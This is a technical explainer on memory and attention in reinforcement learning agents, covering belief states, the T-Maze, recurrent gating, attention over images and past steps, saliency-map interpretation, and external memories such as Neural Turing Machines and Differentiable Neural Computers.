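# Attention as memory addressing in reinforcement learning agents, and when memory makes them worse

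## Why an agent needs memory, and what attention computes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or the layout of a game board, picks an action, and receives a number, the reward. Training aims to maximize total reward over the long run, even if that means a smaller reward at the next step. This total is the return, Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent picks its actions according to a rule called its policy. A value function gives the expected return from a given situation if the agent keeps following its policy. Most learning methods estimate values because a reward may arrive long after the action that led to it.

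Many agents cannot see everything they need. A robot in an office building sees only one stretch of corridor, and a card player sees only its own hand. Such an agent needs a memory model to carry information forward from earlier steps. Recurrent networks, the older way to build one, compress the past into a fixed-size summary. Attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind today's language models, instead scores stored items against a query, turns the scores into weights, and returns a weighted mix of the items' contents.

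### Hidden states and the use of history

An agent that sees the full state of its world needs no memory at all, at least in principle. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the standard formal account. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′), which is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a). The next state and the expected reward depend only on the present state and action, so knowing the earlier states as well would change none of the probabilities. This is the Markov property. It lets the value of a state under a policy π refer to nothing but the states that may follow:

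V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

It also guarantees, when the agent maximises discounted return over an unlimited future, that some optimal policy looks only at the current state.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a set of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The agent receives o but never sees s′. Partial observability means that the current observation does not reveal everything the best choice depends on. In Kaelbling and colleagues' office-robot example, many intersections look alike, and the sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. A memory-free agent, which acts on the current observation alone, has to do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Choosing randomly helps a little, because a robot that sometimes turns left and sometimes right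 escapes endless loops. To do much better, the agent needs a record of past observations and actions.

The fullest such record is the history, hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, sort policies by how many recent steps they take as input, from memory-free policies, which take one, to policies that take the whole history. This largest class always contains an optimal policy, because the history holds all the data the agent has received, and a policy that reads all of it can ignore any part and so copy any policy that reads less. But the history grows at each step, and in all but very small environments an agent rarely meets the same history twice. To generalize, it has to treat many different histories as equivalent.

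The belief state does this without losing anything that matters. It is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state, given the history so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into the new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor O weights each state by how well it fits the new observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

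Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with four squares in a row and the goal on the third. The other three squares look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it is. The agent starts with equal probability on each of the three non-goal squares, so its belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). It moves east and does not see the goal. It can only be on square 2 if it came from square 1, which has probability 0.9 × 0.333 = 0.3. Square 4 also gets 0.3, because an agent already there stays put when it moves east into the wall. Square 1 gets 0.067 from failed moves that started on squares 1 and 2. Dividing by the sum gives (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is (0.1, 0.164, 0, 0.736), so the agent has a good idea of where it is even though its observations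 were all the same.

Two histories that lead to the same belief also lead to the same predictions about every future observation and reward, whatever the agent does next. The belief is therefore a sufficient statistic, meaning that once the agent has it, the rest of the past adds nothing to those predictions. The most probable state alone would not be enough. Two robots may have the same best guess of their location, but one that is 95% sure should walk on, while one that is 40% sure may do better to stop and read a sign.

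Exact belief updates need the functions T and O, which a learning agent does not normally have, and they need a number for every hidden state. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore describe agents' memories as learned stand-ins for a computation that is usually intractable. The general form is

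mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, oₜ)

where mₜ is the memory after step t and f is a function with trainable weights. (The last action usually goes in too.) The policy then reads mₜ in place of the state. Bayes' rule has the same shape, with an old summary and new evidence going in and a new summary coming out, and Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, prove that in some environments even a linear f can carry the belief. Nothing obliges a trained f to reproduce the belief, though. Reward only pushes it to separate those histories that call for different actions.

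### The T-Maze

The T-Maze reduces all this to remembering a single bit. *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short-Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) used a version that later work has often copied. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a "road sign" shows whether the goal lies north or south of the junction at the far end. It walks N steps to the junction and turns. The reward is 4 for the correct turn and −0.1 for the wrong one, and either turn ends the episode. Each step spent standing still also gives −0.1. The observations are three-digit codes: 011 or 110 at the start, depending on the goal, then 101 along the corridor and 010 at the junction.

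A memory-free agent can learn to walk down the corridor, since stepping forward is always correct when it observes 101. At the junction it observes 010 in both kinds of episode, so it turns the correct way half the time, whether it always picks the same direction or chooses randomly between north and south. Its average reward for the turn is (4 − 0.1)/2 = 1.95, compared with 4 for an agent that remembers the sign. In the variant that Ni and colleagues call the Passive T-Maze, the correct goal gives a reward of 1, and the corresponding returns are 0.5 and 1.0.

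The sign shows which side the goal is on, and because the corridor looks the same in both cases, no later observation changes the agent's belief state. The agent can act perfectly with one remembered bit and the current observation. A fixed window of recent observations also works, but if the corridor is longer than the window, the agent has to guess. The task is hard because the learner has to discover, among many useless observations, the one that will matter N steps later. Bakker also describes a noisy version in which two of the three corridor digits are random numbers between 0 and 1. A memory that blended in every observation would soon lose the information from the sign.

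### Recurrent networks and their gates

A recurrent network implements the update directly. In the notation of *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer et al., 2014), it computes hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where xₜ is the input and hₜ is the recurrent state, a vector of fixed size however long the episode lasts. In the simplest version, f multiplies the old state and the new input by weight matrices, adds the results and squashes the sum into a fixed range. Such networks learn badly across long gaps. The error signal that should correct how the network handles the road sign has to travel back from the junction through every intermediate step, and repeated multiplication either shrinks it to almost nothing or makes it enormous.

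Long short-term memory (LSTM) gets around this with a cell whose content passes from step to step by addition. *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, which appears here as *LSTM* (2015), writes the update as

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ zₜ  and  yₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

where ⊙ multiplies vectors element by element, zₜ is the candidate new content, cₜ the cell and yₜ the output. The forget gate fₜ, the input gate iₜ and the output gate oₜ (not to be confused with the observation) are vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes afresh at each step from the current input and its own previous activity. The original design had no forget gate. The cell kept its old content with a fixed weight of 1, which preserved the error signal but left no way to clear the cell. Gers and colleagues added the forget gate in 2000, according to *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures*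 (2015).

In the T-Maze, a good setting opens the input gate at the road sign and keeps it shut in the corridor to block the noise. The output gate can stay shut until the junction, because the stored value isn't needed before then. The forget gate has to stay very close to 1. At 0.99 per step, about half of the stored value survives a corridor of 70 steps, while at 0.9 less than a thousandth does.

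Cho and colleagues proposed a simpler unit, now known as the gated recurrent unit (GRU). It has no separate cell, and a single update gate z sets the mixture of old and new:

hₜ = z ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − z) ⊙ h̃ₜ

A second gate, the reset gate, controls how much of the old state enters the candidate h̃ₜ. When it is near zero, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current input. In a GRU, an element that keeps 90% of its old value takes 10% of the candidate value, whereas an element in an LSTM can keep all of its old value and still add to it. In both designs, each element of the state has its own gate values, so some elements can follow the last few steps while others hold a cue for the whole episode.

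### Attention over past steps

A transformer does without the running summary. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built it for translation, where each word consults the other words of the text. In an agent, each time step can play the part of a word. Every past step leaves two vectors in a cache: a key, against which later queries are matched, and a value, which holds what the step has to offer. The current step produces a query. All three come from the network's internal activations through learned linear maps. With the query q as a row vector, the keys as the rows of a matrix K, the values as the rows of V, and d the length of a key, the result is

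softmax(qKᵀ/√d) V

The product qKᵀ gives one score per stored step, the dot product of the query with that step's key. Each score is divided by √d. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

In a very short T-Maze, an agent at the junction might have only three records: the sign, one corridor square and the junction itself. Let d = 4, and let the query and the sign's key both be (1, 1, 1, 1). Their dot product is 4, so the scaled score is 4/√4 = 2. Let the other two keys be (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which both score 0. The exponentials are e² ≈ 7.39, 1 and 1, which sum to 9.39, so the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Let the sign's value be +1 if it points north and −1 if it points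 south, and let the other two values be 0. Attention then returns about 0.79 or −0.79, and the policy can choose the correct turn based on whether the output is positive or negative.

The weights never reach zero, so irrelevant records always get some of the total weight. In a corridor of 70 steps, with the same scores, the sign is one of 71 records and its weight drops to about 0.10. Its score would have to rise from 2 to about 5.6 to bring the weight back to 0.79. Training can raise the score by making the query and the sign's key longer or better aligned.

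Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a range where training works. If the components of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with d = 64 a typical score is around 8 in size. One score of 8 against two of 0 already gives a weight above 0.999. A small change in the score then barely alters the output, so the learning signal is close to zero. After scaling, the score of 8 becomes 1 and its weight is 0.58, so small changes still affect the output. Vaswani and colleagues suspected this was why unscaled attention did worse with long keys. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) gives it as the standard explanation.

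A working transformer adds several things to this formula. One attention operation produces only one average, so a transformer runs several operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own maps for queries, keys and values. Vaswani and colleagues used eight. One head might give most of its weight to the sign and another to the previous step. During training on whole recorded sequences, a mask sets the scores of later steps to minus infinity, which gives them zero weight, so the network can't use information from those steps. A weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of its items, so the network also adds a position code to each input. Without these codes, the records of two identical corridor squares would be interchangeable. Transformers also add the input of each attention module to its output. These residual connections keep the gradient from vanishing and, as *Machine Learning*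 (2025) explains, serve the same purpose as gates in a recurrent network.

Attention's main advantage for memory is the short path between distant steps. At the junction, the agent can retrieve its record of the sign in one operation, whether the corridor has 5 squares or 500, and the error signal travels back just as directly. In a recurrent network, both the information and the error signal have to pass through every step in between. However, attention needs a cache that grows with each step. It compares each new query with every stored key, which takes work proportional to n × d for n stored steps, while a recurrent layer takes about d² however long the episode has lasted. Attention therefore takes less computation only while n is smaller than d. In practice, designers cap the number of stored steps, and the agent can no longer retrieve a record that drops out of the cache, just as with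 a fixed window.

The keys and values in the formula can come from the present observation or from earlier steps. When they come from parts of the present observation, such as patches of a camera image, attention selects what the agent takes in at that moment and stores nothing. When they come from earlier steps, through either a transformer's cache or an external memory made of separately addressable vectors (slots), the same computation retrieves stored information. An agent that saw the T-Maze through a camera could use attention for both purposes, first to pick out the road sign from the walls around it and then, at the junction, to find the record of the sign. The retrieval depends on the earlier selection, because no query at the junction can recover the sign if it left no trace in what the agent stored at the first step.

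## Attention over the present input: selecting what matters

Attention over the present input can be soft or hard. Soft attention weights image regions, or items in a list of features, by applying softmax to their scores. A small change in a score produces a small change in the output, so gradient descent can tune the scores. Hard attention passes on only a chosen window or a few chosen patches, which can save computation. A small change in a score usually has no effect on the selection, but occasionally swaps one patch for another. Gradients are therefore of little use for training it, and designers often use reinforcement learning or evolution instead.

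### A controller that queries the screen

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, built a soft-attention agent for Atari video games, a standard benchmark. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, turns each frame into a grid of 27 × 20 locations with 128 numbers at each. This stage also includes a recurrent layer that carries information over from earlier frames. The agent splits the 128 numbers at each location into a key of 8 and a value of 120. It then extends both with the same 64 fixed numbers, which encode the location's position on the screen.

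A separate LSTM acts as the controller. A small network turns its state from the previous time step into four queries, one per head. Each head uses its query to compute one weighted sum over all 540 locations. The LSTM's next input consists of the four resulting vectors, the queries, the last action and the last reward. Its output gives the action probabilities and a value estimate.

The queries therefore depend on what the controller has already processed, and the current frame affects only the keys and values. Mott and colleagues call this top-down attention.

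Summing over locations discards the layout of the screen, so the only position information left is in the 64 appended numbers. If the position part of a query is zero, the weight goes to whatever matches its content part, anywhere on the screen, and the position part of the result gives "where" it is. If the content part is zero, the weight goes to a fixed place and the result describes "what" is there. Queries can also mix the two. In the racing game Enduro, one head scanned the horizon for cars and then tracked them, while another stayed on the stretch of road in front of the player.

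Across 57 games, the agent's median score was 407% on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. A feedforward baseline reached 284.5%, and the same baseline with an LSTM on top reached 45%. The means were 1,649%, 1,480% and 1,222%, respectively. Results varied widely between games. In Seaquest the attention agent scored 546.5% against the feedforward baseline's 8.5%, but in Chopper Command it scored 12% against 5,885%. Both baselines also used a deeper image network with no recurrent layer, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gain came from attention.

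A second experiment isolates the effect of top-down queries better. Mott and colleagues trained two variants on seven games, one with learned but constant queries and one that weighted each location by the length of its key. The median score fell from 541% to about 275% with both variants. Final scores dropped sharply in five games and stayed level in Enduro. In Seaquest, the agent with constant queries scored 1,436%, against 28% for the top-down agent. Mott and colleagues note that enemies in Seaquest follow a very specific pattern, which leaves little need for sequential decisions. However, the top-down agent had scored 546.5% on that game in the main comparison, so some of the gap may be chance variation between training runs.

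In this design, everything the policy uses passes through the LSTM, including details that matter only for the current move. *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Suau, He et al., 2019) instead sends the whole observation to the policy through a feedforward path and lets only a filtered part of it into the recurrent memory. In one example, a warehouse robot must collect items before the orders expire after eight steps. The robot needs its present location to choose a move, but to work out how long an order has been open, it only has to remember when the order was active and whether the robot was at the pick-up point. Where the relevant part of the image moves, as the ball does in Breakout, spatial attention selects it again at each step. Suau and colleagues report faster training and better policies than with standard recurrent networks.

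### Adding irrelevant features

Bramlage and Cortese (2020), who also applied attention to past observations in a maze, tested selection directly in *Attention or memory?* by adding useless inputs to seven Atari games. Their agent receives game variables from an existing interface instead of pixels. These variables, such as the positions of the ball and the player, cover the last four time steps, and the experimenters added up to 128 noise features. Each feature has its own query, key and value, and the network replaces it with a weighted mix of all the features. This is self-attention, in which the queries come from the items themselves and not from a controller. The baselines were a convolutional and a fully connected network with roughly as many parameters. Each condition had ten runs with four different random seeds.

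The attention agent with one head learned quickly and scored higher than the baselines when there was little noise. It lost this advantage as the number of noise features rose to 32, and the convolutional network held up better. The agent with four heads learned slowly, but its performance stayed more stable than the baselines' at high noise, up to 128 features. Four heads can track four different combinations of features at once, which may explain this stability, though the experiment does not isolate the cause.

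The experiment shows that attention can select useful variables from a list, but not that it could find a ball among pixels, because the interface had already located the ball. The comparison with the convolutional network also depends on the order of the list. Convolution relates neighboring items first, and the experimenters shuffled the features at the start of each run. When they left the order intact in Pong, with eight noise features, the convolutional network improved, while attention performed about the same. Some of attention's advantage therefore comes from its insensitivity to order. The results also don't show at what noise level extra heads begin to help, because Bramlage and Cortese report learning curves for one head and maximum scores for four, and give no one-head result at 128 noise features.

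### Hard windows and patch bottlenecks

The agent in Sahni and Isbell (2021), *Hard Attention Control by Mutual Information Maximization*, sees only about 6% of an 84 × 84 image at each step, through a 21 × 21 window that it can move anywhere. One learner, the glimpse agent, places the window, and another chooses the moves in the game. Both work from a memory map, a grid of vectors that represents the whole scene. After each glimpse, one network writes what the window showed into the matching part of the map. A second network updates the entire map to allow for movement, and a third turns the map into a reconstruction of the full image.

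Ideally, the glimpse agent would choose the location l that reveals most about the next state s′. Mutual information measures this as

I(s′; l) = H(s′) − H(s′ | l)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term would require averaging over every possible window, and the agent gets only one glimpse per state, so Sahni and Isbell concentrate on the second. They model the state as a Gaussian distribution centered on the reconstruction, which makes a likelier state the same thing as a smaller squared error. A glimpse should reduce the next error most if it lands where the current error is largest. The glimpse agent's reward is therefore the squared difference between the reconstruction and the real image inside the window, plus a small bonus for varying the location. The result is no longer strictly mutual information, but it makes the agent look where its predictions are failing,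 and it needs no reward from the task.

In a game with moving enemies, this method gave a reconstruction error of 0.052 per pixel, compared with 0.061 for random glimpses, 0.083 for glimpses trained on the task reward, and 0.119 for a window fixed on the player. It also earned more reward than the other limited-view agents tested, but less than an agent that saw everything. In a simpler grid world, it again reconstructed the scene best, but all the limited-view agents earned similar rewards, probably because the task did not require an accurate picture. A known weakness of such curiosity-driven methods is that an agent keeps attending to random input, such as a screen of static, because it can never learn to predict it.

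*Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) selects patches instead of a single window. The agent cuts each frame into 529 overlapping patches of 7 × 7 pixels and computes a query and a key of four numbers for each. A softmax then gives each patch a set of attention weights over all the patches, which sum to one. The agent adds up the weights each patch receives, keeps the ten patches with the highest totals, and passes the coordinates of their centers to a 16-unit LSTM. Patches are selected by their appearance, but the policy receives only their locations. Selecting the top ten is not differentiable, so an evolution strategy trains the agent's 3,667 parameters by trying many settings and moving toward the better ones.

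Tang and colleagues then changed the look of a car-racing game without retraining the agents. The world model in their comparison compresses each image into a representation that it can use to reconstruct the whole image. The genetic algorithm and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, train their image networks on the task itself. The table gives average scores over 100 episodes.

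| Agent | Original | Changed colors | Black side bars | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
| PPO | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
| Ten-patch attention | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |

The attention agent's performance barely dropped, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge that these changes suited attention-based methods. When they painted a second, fake lane beside the road, the agent crossed over and drove on it. When they replaced the grass with internet videos, it failed. Even an agent trained from scratch against a background of random noise placed all ten patches on the noise and scored 577. A bottleneck protects the policy only if it selects the right patches, and here narrowing it to five patches lowered the score to 452, while widening it to 20 raised the score to 660.

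*Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) keeps the hard top-k choice but applies it to object-like regions instead of square patches. Heavy distraction remains a problem for the wider family of methods, according to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which cites Tang and colleagues.

### Tests under visual distraction

More recent experiments suggest that attention needs a training signal that indicates what is relevant. *Gaze on the Prize* (Lee, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) compared two forms of soft attention on simulated robot tasks, with PPO as the learning algorithm. Patch attention gives each image region its own weight. Foveal attention weights the image with a single Gaussian, using five numbers for its position and shape. Both reached a 50% success rate sooner than a network without attention on five of six tasks,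 and foveal attention was always the faster of the two. On PushT, however, patch attention did worse than no attention, and so did foveal attention when the experimenters added clutter to the task.

Lee and colleagues fixed this with an extra objective. It finds stored images that look alike but led to different returns, and trains the attention to bring out the features that separate the better outcomes from the worse. With this objective, the agent could solve the cluttered task. On the uncluttered version, it reached 50% success with 1.87 times the baseline's sample efficiency. Foveal attention alone needed fewer steps than the baseline but took 11% longer in real time because each step took longer. With the extra objective, training took 20% less time. The results come from three seeds per condition. Because the objective relies on differences in returns, it provides little training signal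 when nearly every episode earns the same reward.

*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) puts an attention filter in front of DreamerV3, an agent that learns a predictive model of its environment and trains its policy inside that model. The filter divides a 64 × 64 image into an 8 × 8 grid and gives each cell its own weight between 0 and 1. The weights depend on the agent's previous internal state, as in Mott and colleagues' agent, but here the cells do not compete for a fixed total. One part of the training objective penalizes high weights. That penalty alone would push the filter to block everything, so another part requires the network to predict the agent's last action from the change between two filtered images.

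On six movement tasks with a new random photographic background at every step, the filter raised the mean return from 397 to 490, though the agents with and without it both did very badly on two of the tasks, Cartpole Swingup and Hopper Hop. But with plain backgrounds, the mean fell from 777 to 708. Islam and Huber call these results a match, but returns were clearly worse on two tasks, falling from 724 to 474 on Walker Run and from 885 to 755 on Cheetah Run.

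Islam and Huber note that the features that predict an action may not be those that matter for long-term reward. In the T-Maze, for example, the road sign doesn't help predict which step the agent has just taken, so an action-prediction objective doesn't train the filter to keep it, even though the final reward depends on it.

Work on physical robots has also found benefits from attention. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025) replaced the standard pooling of features from a pre-trained image network with a small trainable attention module, and the resulting policies coped much better with changed scenes in simulation and on real robots. *Stereo Multistage Spatial Attention for Real-Time Mobile Manipulation* (2026) tested a robot with unfamiliar objects, half the usual light and a new background, with 30 trials in each condition. Its attention points stayed on the target object, while the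 performance of ACT, a transformer-based controller, dropped significantly. The comparison of the two systems' attention maps is less convincing, because ACT's map averages the channels of its image network instead of showing its attention weights.

### Do attention maps explain decisions?

An attention map shows how much weight each part of the image received. Mott and colleagues have a fairly good case for treating their maps as explanations of what the agent did, since all visual information passes through the weighted sum before reaching the policy. They also tested the maps by pasting an extra fish into Seaquest at a time and place where none had appeared in training, and the agent attended to it, moved toward it and fired. When they blurred small areas of a Ms. Pacman frame, the areas that affected the policy most matched those that one of the heads attended to. They also set every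 weight below a tenth of the maximum to zero. Average scores in four games then ranged from 88% to 116% of the original, with margins of error of 11 to 29 percentage points, so the agent did not depend much on weakly weighted regions.

A high weight still does not prove influence, because an item contributes its weight times its value, and later layers may not use the result. In the T-Maze example, the irrelevant records got some weight but contributed nothing because their values were zero. An attention map can also mislead about location. In Mott and colleagues' agent, convolution and the recurrent layer mix information from neighboring places and earlier frames before the attention step, so the value at a bright spot may describe something that was elsewhere a moment ago.

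Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, object more broadly to saliency maps, a term that covers any heat map of the inputs that matter to a network. They collected 46 claims about agents' behavior from 11 papers and found that only three, and none of the nine based on attention maps, came with further experimental evidence. They then tested some plausible interpretations by changing the state of the game, because changing single pixels can produce images that the game never would. In Breakout, the maps seemed to show an agent aiming at a tunnel through the bricks, but the highlight weakened or strengthened when they moved the bricks sideways. In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score throughout. Different alterations to the score hurt performance by different amounts, but the highlight stayed almost the same.

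These experiments used agents without built-in attention, so they do not directly refute Mott and colleagues' maps. But they show that a map can look meaningful and still mislead researchers about what the agent has learned. Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps to form hypotheses and experiments to test them.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn this advice into a procedure. They add up saliency over whole objects, such as the ball or the paddle, and track the totals through training on a fixed set of images, so that any change must come from the network's weights. They compare the totals across algorithms and reward functions, repeat the analysis with other saliency methods, and check it against behavior, for example by recoloring the bricks in Breakout. They report that differences in the totals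 accompanied measurable differences in behavior, but agree that the totals alone cannot establish that the policy uses a feature.

The dispute is therefore mostly about how much one can learn from an attention map without an experiment. When attention is a true bottleneck, near-zero weights rule out a direct contribution from those locations at that step, which most saliency maps cannot do. To find out whether a highlighted object affects the action, an experimenter has to change the object and see whether the action changes. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated interventions would not work well on recurrent agents, because their memory can carry the effects of one change into the next. An experimenter can avoid this by restoring the same saved memory state before each change.

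## How a query finds a stored record

Addressing is the rule that determines which stored items a read or write accesses and how much weight each one gets. Addressing by content gives the most weight to the records that best match a query, as attention does at the T-Maze junction. Addressing by location selects a slot by its position in the memory, regardless of its contents. Addressing by time depends on when records entered the memory, so a read can, for example, move from one record to the one written next.

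Content addressing works when the agent knows part of what it is looking for. A query for a red door can return a record that also contains the room where the agent saw it. Content addressing works less well when the contents are arbitrary. *Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014) gives the example of a program that multiplies x by y. The program has to work for any two values, so it needs a fixed place to find each variable and can't search for the values themselves. Addressing by time suits an agent that has to repeat a route, because their order may be the only thing that connects one turn to the next.

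Content addressing can in principle find records by position or time, since a record can store its own position or time. But Graves and colleagues found built-in location addressing essential for some kinds of generalization in their experiments.

### Five stages of a read

The Neural Turing Machine consists of a neural network called the controller and a matrix M whose N rows are the memory slots. A read gives each slot i a weight w(i), with the weights summing to one, and returns the weighted sum Σᵢ w(i) M(i). This is the same weighted average as in attention, except that the whole content of a slot serves as both key and value. The machine is distinctive in how it computes the weights.

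It first compares the controller's query q with each slot by cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors and ranges from −1 to 1. It then multiplies each similarity K by a positive number β, which controls the sharpness, and applies softmax:

wᶜ(i) = exp(β K(q, M(i))) / Σⱼ exp(β K(q, M(j)))

Suppose one of five slots matches the query perfectly, with similarity 1, and the other four have similarity 0. The matching slot gets a weight of 0.40 if β = 1 and 0.97 if β = 5.

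The third stage is interpolation. A gate g between 0 and 1 blends the new weights with those from the previous time step:

wᵍ = g wᶜ + (1 − g) wₜ₋₁

At g = 1 the read depends only on content, and at g = 0 it stays where it was. Next comes a shift, which moves the weights along the memory, with the last slot followed by the first. The controller outputs a weight s for each allowed shift, for example one slot back, none, or one slot forward:

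w̃(i) = Σⱼ wᵍ(j) s(i − j)

If s puts all its weight on a single shift, the focus moves cleanly. In Graves and colleagues' example, the three shifts have weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, which turns a weight of 1 on a single slot into 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on three neighboring slots. A second application leaves 0.66 in the middle, and after ten only 0.29 remains there in a large memory. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026) describes the same blurring as the reason for the last stage, sharpening, which raises each weight to a power γ ≥ 1 and rescales:

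w(i) = w̃(i)^γ / Σⱼ w̃(j)^γ

With γ = 2, the weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 become about 0.015, 0.97 and 0.015.

These stages allow three kinds of read. With g = 1 and no shift, the machine looks up a record by content. With g = 1 and a shift of one, it finds a record and reads its neighbor, which is useful if the first record marks the start of a block. With g = 0 and a shift of one at every step, it reads the slots in order without comparing their contents. An agent could use this to read back a route it had written into consecutive slots. Every stage is differentiable, so gradient descent can train the controller to choose among the three kinds of read.

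### Keeping track of order and free space

Reading slots in order recovers a sequence only if the machine wrote it into neighboring slots. If the write jumps elsewhere in memory, the order of the records before and after the jump is lost. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) lists this among the drawbacks of the Neural Turing Machine, along with its inability to free used slots or stop blocks of records from overlapping. The paper's Differentiable Neural Computer keeps the content lookup but replaces the shifts with two mechanisms that track how memory is used.

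Each slot has a usage number between 0 and 1. Writing to a slot raises its usage, and the controller can lower it after a read to release the slot. A new record goes mainly to the least-used slot. For example, three slots with usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 get allocation weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0. The controller can also find a slot by content and write to it, using an erase-and-add rule to change its contents.

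The other is a matrix of temporal links. Its entry L[i, j] is close to 1 if the machine wrote to slot i immediately after slot j, even if many time steps passed between the two writes. Multiplying L by the previous read weights moves the focus forward to the records written next, and multiplying by the transpose of L moves it backward:

f = L wₜ₋₁  and  b = Lᵀ wₜ₋₁

The final read weights are a mixture, w = π₁b + π₂c + π₃f, where c comes from content lookup and the controller sets the three proportions. If the machine wrote a route into slots 7, 2 and 5, in that order, a content query can find slot 7, and two forward reads then return slots 2 and 5.

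In one experiment, the network received part of the London Underground map as triples of two stations and the line connecting them, and wrote each triple to its own slot. It then received a starting station and a list of lines to follow. One read head used the temporal links to retrieve these instructions in order. Another looked up connections by content, using a query that contained the current station and the line but no destination. The query best matched the complete triple, which supplied the missing station. On random seven-step routes, the network was right 98.8% of the time. The best LSTM that Graves and colleagues found did not complete the first lesson of the training curriculum for this task.

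That training was supervised, but they also used reinforcement learning to train the Differentiable Neural Computer on a puzzle with up to six numbered blocks on a 3 × 3 board. The agent received several goals, each with a letter and a list of constraints such as "block 6 below 2", and was only then told which goal to carry out. In 20 training runs for each network, the Differentiable Neural Computer completed the curriculum and the LSTM did not. During execution, the read heads focused on the slots that contained the chosen goal. The memory also held more than the instructions, since a simple classifier could use its contents just after the agent wrote a goal to predict the agent's first move toward that goal. The classifier was 89% accurate, compared with 17% for guesses based on how often each move occurred. The comparison with an LSTM shows the benefit of the whole external memory, but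 doesn't separate the contribution of the links from that of content lookup.

The number of links grows quickly with the size of the memory, because N slots need N² links. The largest memories in these experiments had 512 slots, which makes about 262,000 possible links. A sparse version keeps at most eight links into and out of each slot, and Graves and colleagues report no discernible loss in performance.

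### A transformer's cache and the edge of its window

A transformer's cache keeps a separate key and value for each record, so a record can match on one feature and return another. The cache has no shifts, usage numbers or links. A head can use the position codes to favor the previous step or records of a certain age, but the network has to learn to do this.

Bramlage and Cortese tested this kind of memory with a window of 32 steps. Their maze is 9 × 7 cells, and the agent sees only the 5 × 5 cells around it. Rewards alternate between the top left and top right corners, so the agent has to walk in a figure eight, and the side of the last reward determines the side of the next. If the agent goes to the wrong side, it has to complete another figure eight without a reward before it can earn one again. The attention agent had two layers with four heads each, and the baseline had two LSTM layers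 of 32 units. Bramlage and Cortese trained each agent ten times for a million steps.

Both solved the task consistently, and the attention agent learned slightly faster. All four heads gave high weight to the first observation of the most recent reward at every step, not just at the junction. Two also tracked when the agent passed through the central corridor. A version with one head earned only a small fraction of the possible score. This fits the idea that the agent needs at least two records at once, one for the side of the last reward and one for its own position, but a single head also gives the network less capacity.

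Another test supports this reading. When Bramlage and Cortese replaced every unrewarded observation with a random one, the trained agent could not solve the maze at all, even though the reward observation was still in its memory. An agent trained with random observations from the start did eventually learn, possibly by relying on the time since the last reward.

If the agent took so long that the reward observation left the 32-step window, it chose between left and right at random. The LSTM has no such cutoff, but it may still lose the information.

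### How the weight thins out

A longer window would have kept the reward observation within reach, but every extra record competes for weight. Suppose the right record's score is higher than all the others by a lead of Δ, and the other n − 1 records have equal scores. Softmax then gives the right record a weight of

w = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

A lead of 5 makes e^Δ about 148. Among 10 records, the weight is 148/157, or 0.94. Among 1,000 records it is 148/1,147, or 0.13, and the other 999 records share the remaining 0.87. Solving for the lead gives

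Δ = ln(w / (1 − w)) + ln(n − 1)

To keep a weight of 0.9, the right record needs a lead of about 4.4 among 10 records and 9.1 among 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in the number of records adds about 2.3. If the lead has an upper limit, the weight of any single record approaches zero as the cache grows.

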